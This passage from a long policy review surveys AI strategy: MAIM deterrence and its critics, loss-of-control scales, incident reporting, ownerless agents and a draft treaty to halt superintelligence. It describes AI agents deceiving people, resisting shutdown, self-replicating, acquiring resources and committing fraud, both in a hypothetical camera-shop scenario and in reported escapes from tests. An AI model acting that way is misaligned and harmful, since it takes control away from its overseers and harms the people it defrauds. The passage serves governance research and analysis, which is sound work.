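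The competitiveness pillar covers what a country needs to stay strong. The most urgent need is a domestic supply of advanced AI chips, because the West depends on Taiwan for them and China might invade it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want secure supplies of drones and easier immigration for AI scientists. They would bring AI into military command but require human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. An officer who had to approve every minor engagement would soon approve requests without reading them.

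The same pillar contains most of their proposals for keeping AI answerable to people. AI agents would have duties modeled on the law. They would take reasonable care not to harm the public and would not lie. They would owe the person they worked for fiduciary duties like those a lawyer owes a client, including loyalty and providing enough information for informed consent. Each agent would carry an identifier linking it to a person or organization legally responsible for it. AIs would have no rights for the foreseeable future.

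AI systems also pick up values in training that nobody chose. In their discussion of AI security, Hendrycks and colleagues propose replacing these with values from a citizens' assembly. Members would deliberate and vote on policies, and developers would train models to learn the assembly's preferences and apply them to new cases. Regular updates would keep the models in line with changes in public opinion.

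Their boldest proposal is to give each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. If AI can do most work, the owners of datacenters could end up with most of the income. A tax on AI services could pay for rebates to everyone else, but a later government could stop the payments. Workers have influence today partly because they can refuse to work. The keys would similarly let citizens refuse to supply computing power, as long as whoever controlled the datacenters respected them.

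### Which remedy for which danger

Hendrycks and colleagues match six threats to their three pillars in a table. They assign destabilizing superweapons and loss of control over a recursion to deterrence, and terrorism and AI agents that someone releases to nonproliferation. Under competitiveness, they propose domestic chipmaking to address the shift in economic power toward countries with the most chips, and AI forecasts and fiduciary duties to address erosion of control.

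Under this scheme, if American engineers are about to lose control of a recursion, China is supposed to stop them. The arrangement is strange but has some logic, since a president or a company's board may have staked too much on a project to halt it, while a rival has strong reasons to want it stopped. But the rival acts on its own fears, so it could sabotage a well-run project as readily as a reckless one. It would also have to notice the danger in time.

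Nonproliferation makes sense against released agents because securing chips and model weights might stop a lone fanatic whom threats may not deter. It works only in advance, because export controls cannot contain an agent once it has copied itself to servers in several countries.

Erosion of control gives saboteurs no target. No foreign government would attack a datacenter because American managers had stopped understanding their own supply chains. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on better-informed decisions. AI forecasts would show leaders the long-term effects of a choice. Before the welfare agency gave appeals to a second AI system, for example, a forecast might show that in ten years nobody would know how to reverse a refusal. Fiduciary duties would oblige both systems to explain what they were doing and to get consent for important decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede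 that automation naturally reduces direct human control over particular decisions, and they aim to protect control over the pivotal ones.

"Superintelligence Strategy" attributes the gradual erosion of human control to competition, yet oddly looks for the remedy under competitiveness. Its proposed metrics for progress include the number of advanced chips whose location is unknown and the share of computing power that a recursion project devotes to safeguards, but none would show whether a country was gradually losing control.

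### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually, and they do not oppose superintelligence. In the meantime, they expect safer AI to make countries richer, which would give leaders more to lose from conflict. Relations might then improve enough for countries to attempt a recursion together. It would go slowly, under the supervision of several countries, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits. There would be time for human review because no country would be trying to overtake another.

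This makes MAIM a way to buy time, as a lead was for Aschenbrenner. Under MAIM, both sides would have the time, so neither would have to guess how far behind the other was. Hendrycks and colleagues only briefly describe how to use it, and they name no body to supervise the recursion. They would like the accepted risk to stay near Compton's three in a million, but no one knows how to calculate the risk of a recursion with anything like that precision.

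### Can a rival see what it is supposed to stop?

Critics responded within two months. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote for RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. David Abecassis published *Refining MAIM* under his own name at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known member has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI.

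Nuclear deterrence relies on incoming missiles being impossible to overlook. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They judged that MAIM lacked four of them, including visibility, and that the other three were in doubt. A government could hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and even a project in plain view might tell outsiders little about what its AI could do. Abecassis added that developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they often make a model much more capable after training it. Foreign spies have to guess at these capabilities from a distance. The same difficulty was Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

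Abecassis also found the plan circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. This is fair, and it also counts against Aschenbrenner's plan. But MAIM depends on visibility more than a race does, because under MAIM, governments would attack based on what they see.

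They have a better answer to the charge of circularity. Intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to spy on AI companies, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". A government could use what its spies find to press for inspections, then rely less on spies as the inspections improved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise treats visibility as something states can increase. The most dangerous period would then be the beginning, when governments would be basing threats on intelligence like the estimate that misdated the first Soviet bomb by four years.

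### Where is the red line?

Deterrence usually involves a red line, an act that will trigger a response. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objected that a state could approach such a line gradually, as did Wildeford and Delaney. If AI does half of a laboratory's research in January, three-quarters in June and nearly all by December, there is no obvious day on which China should act. Abecassis also thought the line was too close to the point of danger, since a recursion might move too fast for a rival to recognize it and respond.

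Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They also argued that deterrence does not require precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

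The example of an attack on the power grid gives the argument less support than it needs. Nobody knows exactly what response such an attack would bring, but everybody would notice the blackout. An intelligence recursion may be hard to recognize. States could then be unsure whether an offense has taken place, which leads to mistakes rather than the caution that uncertainty about punishment can produce.

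Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of enough of them to train a frontier model. Both are easier to monitor and stop, but stopping them would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins, but the two sides still disagree about how many of AI's benefits to give up. The original strategy would leave everyday AI services alone, while a limit on chips would restrict them too.

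### Would the threat work, and would it start a war?

Even a government that saw a clear violation might not dare to respond. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* cites the RAND critics' argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that even the middle steps of escalation, such as cyberattacks, are too risky.

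The RAND critics also doubted that the threat would change a determined rival's mind, because giving up a project would leave the rival about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose a project costs $300 billion and a government believes a strategic monopoly would be worth a hundred times as much. If the government would lose only the project to sabotage, the attempt is worthwhile on average whenever its chance of success is above 1%.

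The obvious remedy is to threaten something worse than losing the project, but Abecassis warned that this would replace deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, with deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate. He also doubted that denial alone could work. In the war games he had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

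In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the critics were judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, which requires a country to know who attacked it and to have weapons left. MAIM is meant to stop a project before completion, as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear program, and the prospect of sabotage can deter a country even if nobody could trace the sabotage. They also argued that MAIM can be useful without stopping the project. A determined rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and might avoid the methods its adversaries feared most. If it continued despite every warning, it would reveal its intentions.

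This answers the objections about tracing attacks and surviving a first strike, but it does less to answer the fear of escalation. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but the United States and China both have them. Hendrycks and Khoja write that once a rival had ignored every warning, other states could consider "sober next steps", which at that stage can hardly mean anything but force. They argue that the danger comes from the race itself, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. That may be right, but rivals would have to agree on those warnings and inspections while each suspects the other of preparing to dominate it.

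Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later estimated the probability that the whole argument holds, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thought there was a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he put the chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60%. He put the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war at 60% too. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole, and they weaken the claim that MAIM is the default.

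Delaney treated whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question. People who think researchers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while people who fear nuclear war more may not. Supporters of MAIM would put datacenters in remote places and leave them exposed, while supporters of an American lead would harden them and threaten severe retaliation. Both groups could support research into alignment and into ways of verifying an agreement.

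### RAND's alternatives in 2026

In early 2026, Mazarr went beyond criticism and made a proposal of his own. He argued that MAIM is designed for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize a monopoly. He thinks mutual threats would then make each side watch the other with something close to paranoia. He also argues that MAIM reverses nuclear logic by making it the rule to strike first, when the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain from doing so.

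His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would begin with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would watch foreign AI programs closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, work on alignment and control, and hidden, dispersed or hardened AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. (Mueller was one of the original RAND critics.) They would prepare the country to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology took, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

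A government cannot follow both schools, because RAND recommends hardening that supporters of MAIM consider provocative. The choice depends largely on how quickly a lead could grow. If progress stays gradual, MAIM risks a war over an advantage that would never have been decisive. But if a recursion can turn a lead of a few months into a monopoly, a promise not to interfere would require China to let that happen.

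The two schools also prepare for different accidents. Mazarr expects AI systems to cause serious harm on their own at times, and he wants society to be able to detect and recover from it. Those abilities would not stop a recursion already underway in another country. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent an accident caused by such a recursion, because they think there may be only one chance to get it right.

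## The case for treating loss of control as a security incident

Racing and deterrence are both ways of managing rival states. Other researchers, most of them at think tanks, expect AI systems to slip out of control occasionally, whatever states do to one another. They want governments to handle such losses of control much as they handle cyberattacks and plane crashes, by agreeing on what counts as an incident, watching for early signs, requiring companies to report incidents, and deciding beforehand who responds.

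In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five national security problems that AGI might create. It might give a country a wonder weapon, shift the balance of power between states, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, act as an entity with its own agency, or make the world less stable while states compete to build it. The fourth problem includes two different worries. An AI might pursue goals its designers did not intend and, in the extreme case, resist being switched off. People might also rely on AI to run systems too complex for anyone to fully understand, and lose their own agency as they came to rely on it more. Most security work since then has focused on AI that resists human control, with much less attention to human reliance on AI.

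An AI with agency is hard for a defense ministry to categorize, because it is neither a weapon nor an enemy state. The closest comparisons are industrial accidents and computer worms, which governments handle with alarms, drills and repair crews. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), RAND's Somani, Friedman and colleagues took this approach, arguing that emergency protocols could limit the damage if an advanced AI failed and disrupted essential services.

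### What should set off the alarm

Raising an alarm about loss of control requires a definition of it, and existing definitions differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed them in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Some writers think only a superintelligence could escape human control, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a "sufficiently capable machine" could. Some definitions are about control and others about oversight, which an AI can evade even while its operators can still switch it off.

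Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether it counts if people can regain control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Suppose an agent escapes on Monday and engineers shut down its last copy on Thursday. They lost control for three days under the European definition, but not under the report's, because they had a way to regain it.

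A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly, to include any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms of this kind could persuade people that loss of control is a remote and speculative threat.

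A British government discussion paper for its 2023 summit on AI safety described two ways people could lose control. They could hand over important decisions to AI under economic and geopolitical pressure, or AI systems could work to increase their own influence. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has focused more narrowly on abilities it can measure. RepliBench, its 2025 set of tests, breaks self-replication into obtaining a model's weights, copying them to new computers, acquiring money and computing power, and staying there for a long time. These tests can measure whether an agent could escape, but not how many decisions people have already handed over. The institute also treats misbehavior in its own work as a security matter. According to Scientific American, it declared a security incident after an agent under test targeted a real software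 maintainer with potentially deceptive behavior.

### Three ways to grade the danger

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by its consequences. They plotted 12 scenarios from earlier research by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This gave them three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for events of national significance.
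- A bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundaries are deliberately rough. The chart uses economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, which makes very different scenarios comparable but leaves no obvious place for an irreversible loss that costs little money.

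The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, grades the warning signs instead. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed a method called indications and warning, in which intelligence analysts watch agreed signs to detect a threat early. An analyst who fears an invasion might watch for field hospitals near a border. For AI, they propose seven indicators:

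- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to behave
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable users
- deceiving people about facts or leaving out important ones
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that the developers instilled by mistake
- drifting away from safe behavior over time

They define loss of control as an AI diverging so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. At level 0 of their scale, no AI system shows any of the indicators. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across several deployments. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, measurable harm and three or more indicators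 in a single case. At level 5, the controls have failed, corrections do not work, and the harm is large.

The paper reports that each of the seven indicators has already appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. But its scale depends on a clear line between tests and deployment, and models crossed that line in the summer of 2026 when they broke out of tests and attacked real organizations.

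*Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, grades AI agents by their independence. The Center for a New American Security, which also published Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, released the report in November 2026. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a review that an AI agent wrote for a personal blog, the report's central distinction is between persistent and sovereign agents. Both run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely.

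A minimally sovereign agent keeps itself running on some computer and can change its own directives. Five other abilities make it more dangerous: acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. Hayum and his coauthors call these agents "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control" in their subtitle, and think they will be possible soon, if they are not already.

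### An agent that outlives its operator

Suppose the owner of a small online camera parts shop sets up an AI agent to run it. The agent uses a downloaded model on a rented server and has access to a bank account. The owner dies without telling anyone about the agent, and it goes on buying, selling and paying the server bill.

Some months later the hosting company asks for proof of identity. The agent invents a person, rents a server elsewhere under that name and copies itself there. By the following year it has rewritten its instructions so that staying in operation comes before selling camera parts. It lives on fraud, and copies of it run in a dozen countries. On a straightforward reading, the three scales would grade it like this:

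| What the agent does | Stix and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the shop as instructed after the owner's death | Deviation at most | Level 0 | Persistent |
| Lies to a hosting company and copies itself to a new server | Deviation | Level 2 or level 4 | Persistent |
| Puts its survival first, commits fraud and spreads | Bounded loss if the damage reaches national scale | Level 4, or level 5 if nobody can stop it and the harm is large | Sovereign |

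The scales disagree most in the middle row, where the agent has deceived someone, avoided a shutdown and acquired resources without permission. On IST's scale, those three indicators together suggest level 4, although a single isolated incident suggests level 2. Stix and colleagues at Apollo would still call it a deviation, because the agent has done little damage and a hosting company that knew the truth could remove it. An official might therefore raise an alarm over a minor case when using IST's scale, or wait until containment had become expensive when using Apollo's.

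Unlike the other scales, the CNAS distinction marks the point when the agent stops working for the shop and starts working for itself. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this change, because the agent's accounts could be identical whether it stays alive in order to sell camera parts or has made survival its goal and sells the parts to achieve it.

The first row is odd for a different reason. No human directs the agent any longer, and the only person who could have stopped it is dead, but it is still within its authorized limits. IST's definition describes an AI that leaves those limits, so it doesn't cover this case.

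### What they want governments to do

Most of these researchers want a legal duty to report incidents, but it is hard to decide how serious an event must be before the duty applies. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026). California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but its officials said this one did not meet the threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which describes that decision, adds that OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but that EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

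*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a neater test for what counts as an incident. Before deploying an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", which sets out claims about why the model is safe enough to release. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. For instance, a company that had claimed its model could not copy itself to outside servers would have to report the model doing so, even if nobody was harmed. The company and the agency would not have to agree on whether anyone had "lost control". But a company could write claims so vague that almost nothing would weaken them, so the government would need the power to reject a bad case.

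Reports also depend on what companies choose to look for and disclose. In a July commentary on the Hugging Face attack, CNAS (2026) cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders than those that stay inside their own systems. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents and see more of how companies use their models internally, according to LawAI. Federal policy has so far relied on demands made without new legislation and on voluntary guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

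*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, puts part of the blame on the laboratories. It found deep flaws in their cybersecurity and in how governments oversee AI. Observatorio Global UDLAP's short summary of the commentary, also titled *Out of Bounds*, calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports of breaches during testing and stronger evaluation requirements.

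Stix and colleagues would reduce the number of incidents by limiting what AI systems have the opportunity to do. Researchers do not yet know which abilities or tendencies lead to a loss of control, so they suggest working on three things that people can already adjust:

- *Deployment context* is where an AI system works and what it does there. Deployers should check whether a failure could spread to other systems, above all in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.
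- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world, such as a bank account. Deployers should ask whether it needs each one, and what else it could do with it.
- *Permissions* set what the AI may do with those resources without asking. It should have only those it needs for the task.

These are ordinary precautions, and they would have helped with the camera shop. The owner could have capped the agent's spending, or had it stop unless a person renewed its authority every month. But every such limit makes an agent less convenient, and Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments toward granting broader permissions.

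Prevention will sometimes fail, so governments also need a plan for when it does. CNAS (2025) lists incident response among three capacities the US government should build, along with awareness of AI developments and the ability to change policy quickly. Under the incident regime with the 24-hour deadline, a government agency could coordinate an emergency containment. Officials would need to consider the side effects in advance, because cutting off a datacenter or network to stop an AI agent could also cut off hospitals and supply chains that depend on it.

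According to Hermes, Hayum and his coauthors use the Conficker Working Group as a model for a standing organization. Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and checked a new list of web addresses each day for orders from its makers. Microsoft, internet companies and security researchers worked together to register or block those addresses, which largely cut the makers off from the worm. The worm remained on many computers for years but did far less damage than people had feared.

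The response to Conficker shows that competitors can cooperate quickly against a shared threat. But the group never removed the worm from all the infected machines, and it didn't have to, because Conficker was fairly harmless without orders. A sovereign agent would need no orders, so a similar group would have to find every copy or cut them all off from money and computing power.

Someone also has to be accountable. Hayum and his coauthors want Congress to make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm those agents cause. This could deter companies from being careless, and it gives victims someone to sue. It does little in the camera shop case, because the owner is dead and never intended to release anything, and the server contract is with a person who does not exist.

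### Living with agents that nobody owns

Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, doubts that governments can prevent such agents from existing. In *on the loose*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that they are inevitable and that people will have to live alongside some of them.

Ball takes the idea of a "self-sovereign" agent from Qu, Zhao and colleagues. *Self-Sovereign Agent* defines it as an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. It would decide what to do, buy its own computing power, move between hosting companies and adapt as conditions changed. Ball distinguishes being self-sovereign from being rogue. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue, but they never left OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent may be law-abiding, but there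 is no single place where someone could shut it down.

Ball's case for inevitability rests partly on customers' demand for agents that can work for a long time on their own. A capable agent with a distant goal has reason to protect its money, passwords and copies, whatever the goal is. Better alignment would help, but no one can impose it on every AI company. Ball also says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents deliberately. This is a strong case that some will exist but weaker evidence of how many, and Ball admits he doesn't know the number. Large models are expensive to run, so the number depends on whether an agent can earn enough to support itself. Some agents would do freelance work online, but he expects competition to drive wages down and thinks many would turn to crime.

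Ball therefore opposes a complete ban. Shutting all self-sovereign agents out of the legal economy would leave them no income except crime, much as the war on drugs worsened some problems of the drug trade. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he would give each agent an identifier that in most cases led back to a responsible person. But agents without an owner could also register, and do business as long as they obeyed the law. If one committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. Ball would limit what ownerless agents could do in the physical world, for instance by stopping them from buying houses or operating bulldozers. He also wants people to keep the right to speak anonymously.

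Under this system, the camera shop's agent could have registered after its owner's death and gone on trading. Once it turned to fraud, it would have lost its accounts. But the system works only if hosting companies almost everywhere check the register, and one country with lax rules could shelter many criminal agents. The comparison with the drug trade also assumes that agents respond to incentives roughly as people do. That may be true of an agent whose goal is to stay in business, but nobody knows how many agents will have that goal. Ball thinks that no one is close to building the system and that Americans may not trust whoever tries.

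Ball's proposal is compatible with liability for people who release agents, and he suspects that deliberate release may one day be a crime. His deeper disagreement with the CNAS recommendations is over the goal. They aim to prevent or stop sovereign agents, whereas Ball thinks such agents are here to stay and the task is to keep the harmful ones from multiplying.

### A system, an operator and a normal state

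Ball's is the exception. The three scales, and most of the plans for reporting and response, assume an AI system that somebody can identify, an operator who ought to be in charge of it, and a normal state to return to. The older meanings of "loss of control" that Stix and colleagues collected have the same structure. A car is out of control when it swerves off the path its driver intended, and an aircraft when it leaves its flight path. In the nuclear industry, the phrase can mean that a licensed radioactive source has gone missing.

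Because of this structure, officials can start on the approach without a treaty or a theory of superintelligence, and it would be useful even if the worst fears turned out to be wrong. It is very well suited to incidents in which an agent copies itself to a foreign server.

Treating loss of control as a security incident doesn't suit the welfare agency, where everybody knows which AI systems make the decisions and who operates them. The systems have stayed within their authorized limits, so no indicator has appeared and there is nothing to report. An emergency team also couldn't bring back the caseworkers. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their playbook because it is too uncertain for their method, which plots concrete scenarios on a chart.

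They do leave some room for slow change. They expect society eventually to reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. This state results from the same competitive pressure that drives what Hendrycks and colleagues call erosion of control, not from any single decision. The trigger could be a misaligned AI or a plain malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Once society is in this state, they argue, people would have to prevent a trigger indefinitely, through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

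Hendrycks and colleagues count such dependence as a loss of control in itself, whereas Stix and colleagues treat it as a condition that makes a later disaster possible. In the case of the welfare agency, Stix and colleagues would worry about the appeals system breaking down, but the claimants already have a problem while it still works.

IST's *Q&A* (2026) comes closer to describing the gradual process as the loss itself. In its account, loss of control will probably emerge gradually, with AI models influencing social life, the economy and decision-making. It borrows Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." But drift is the only indicator on its list that is gradual by definition, and drift concerns changes in the AI's behavior rather than how much people depend on it. If every AI system in a country behaved like the welfare agency's, the country could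 hand over its whole administration to AI and remain at level 0.

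## The case for an international halt, and China's official view

Advocates of an international halt want governments to stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence. Incident reports and emergency teams, by contrast, deal with AI systems that already exist and leave companies free to build stronger ones. The advocates argue that even a government that wants only to protect its own country should want nobody, itself included, to build superintelligence yet. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise think self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

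### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford, gives the fullest version of the argument for an international halt. Katzke and Futerman borrow two premises from people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman defend neither premise, but argue that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid a race.

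The danger of war depends on both premises. As in the argument for MAIM, Chinese leaders who know that a finished American system would neutralize their nuclear deterrent may prefer a limited attack to waiting. They would hold off if they had not grasped what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. They might also hold off if the project was secret, but its datacenters, power use and staff would be hard to hide. Or they might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the United States has no lead to give up for safety work. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the research, and force is China's main remaining option if they can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in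 war.

A supporter of racing could object that governments are often slow and badly informed. China might not understand the stakes this year but might in two years, so the United States should start now, with some hope of finishing undisturbed. This objection is reasonable, but the plan then depends on Chinese leaders staying ignorant while American officials and executives talk publicly about dominance.

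The argument about loss of control assumes only that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe. If the assumption is true, losing control is also more likely. A state would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very suddenly, because otherwise rivals could keep up, and sudden improvement leaves little time to replace safeguards that no longer work on the stronger system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

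A supporter of racing could argue that the improvement need not be sudden. A country might pull ahead over several years and test each generation of AI before building the next. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would then have time to see defeat coming and intervene, and that the technology would probably spread to them anyway. The second point is weaker, since the United States could slow the spread with export controls on chips. Aschenbrenner would object on different grounds, since he expected sudden improvement but thought a project with a two-year lead could slow down during the most dangerous months.

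If superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, whoever ran the project would also have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. Aschenbrenner looked to the American Constitution to check that power.

### When would a rival hold back?

A state can have reason to join a race even if the race is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an American government that believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival will build. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building to 5%, it should stop.

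Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. People who think a race is inevitable often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the trust dilemma, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

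Much depends on the 2 points for racing alone. A government that trusted its engineers to control superintelligence might value winning at 20 points, and then it should race whatever its rival does. So states face a trust dilemma only if leaders on both sides fear what would happen if they won.

### A draft agreement

In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI, including MAIM critic David Abecassis, published the text of a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to all countries. The researchers estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

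The agreement limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Training that takes between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone may train a smaller model without asking.

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train larger ones.

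To enforce the limits, the coalition would find and monitor the world's AI chips. Inspectors would use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence reports and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep unmonitored chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were running old models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of this checking.

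The agreement would also ban research on more capable general models, but not on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at this rate, a legal training run could match one that would take 243 times as many operations today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for inspectors to interview.

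Each country would enforce the agreement at home and promise at least not to obstruct reasonable action against violators elsewhere. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then efforts to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues rely on states to act for their own security, without a world government, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten all of them. Here their plan resembles MAIM, but a treaty would define the offense and provide a way to settle disputes before anyone used force.

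The halt might last for decades. Before ending it, governments might want to see a several-year record of researchers solving alignment problems, and perhaps answers to unemployment and the concentration of power as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, though someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand would have much less reason to accept them.

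They thought the agreement would work if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay would weaken it. They wanted a halt before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that the coalition would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. That point may be close. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing a large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. Writing code is only part of research, but a halt agreed now would probably have to be more intrusive than the draft agreement.

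### Cheating

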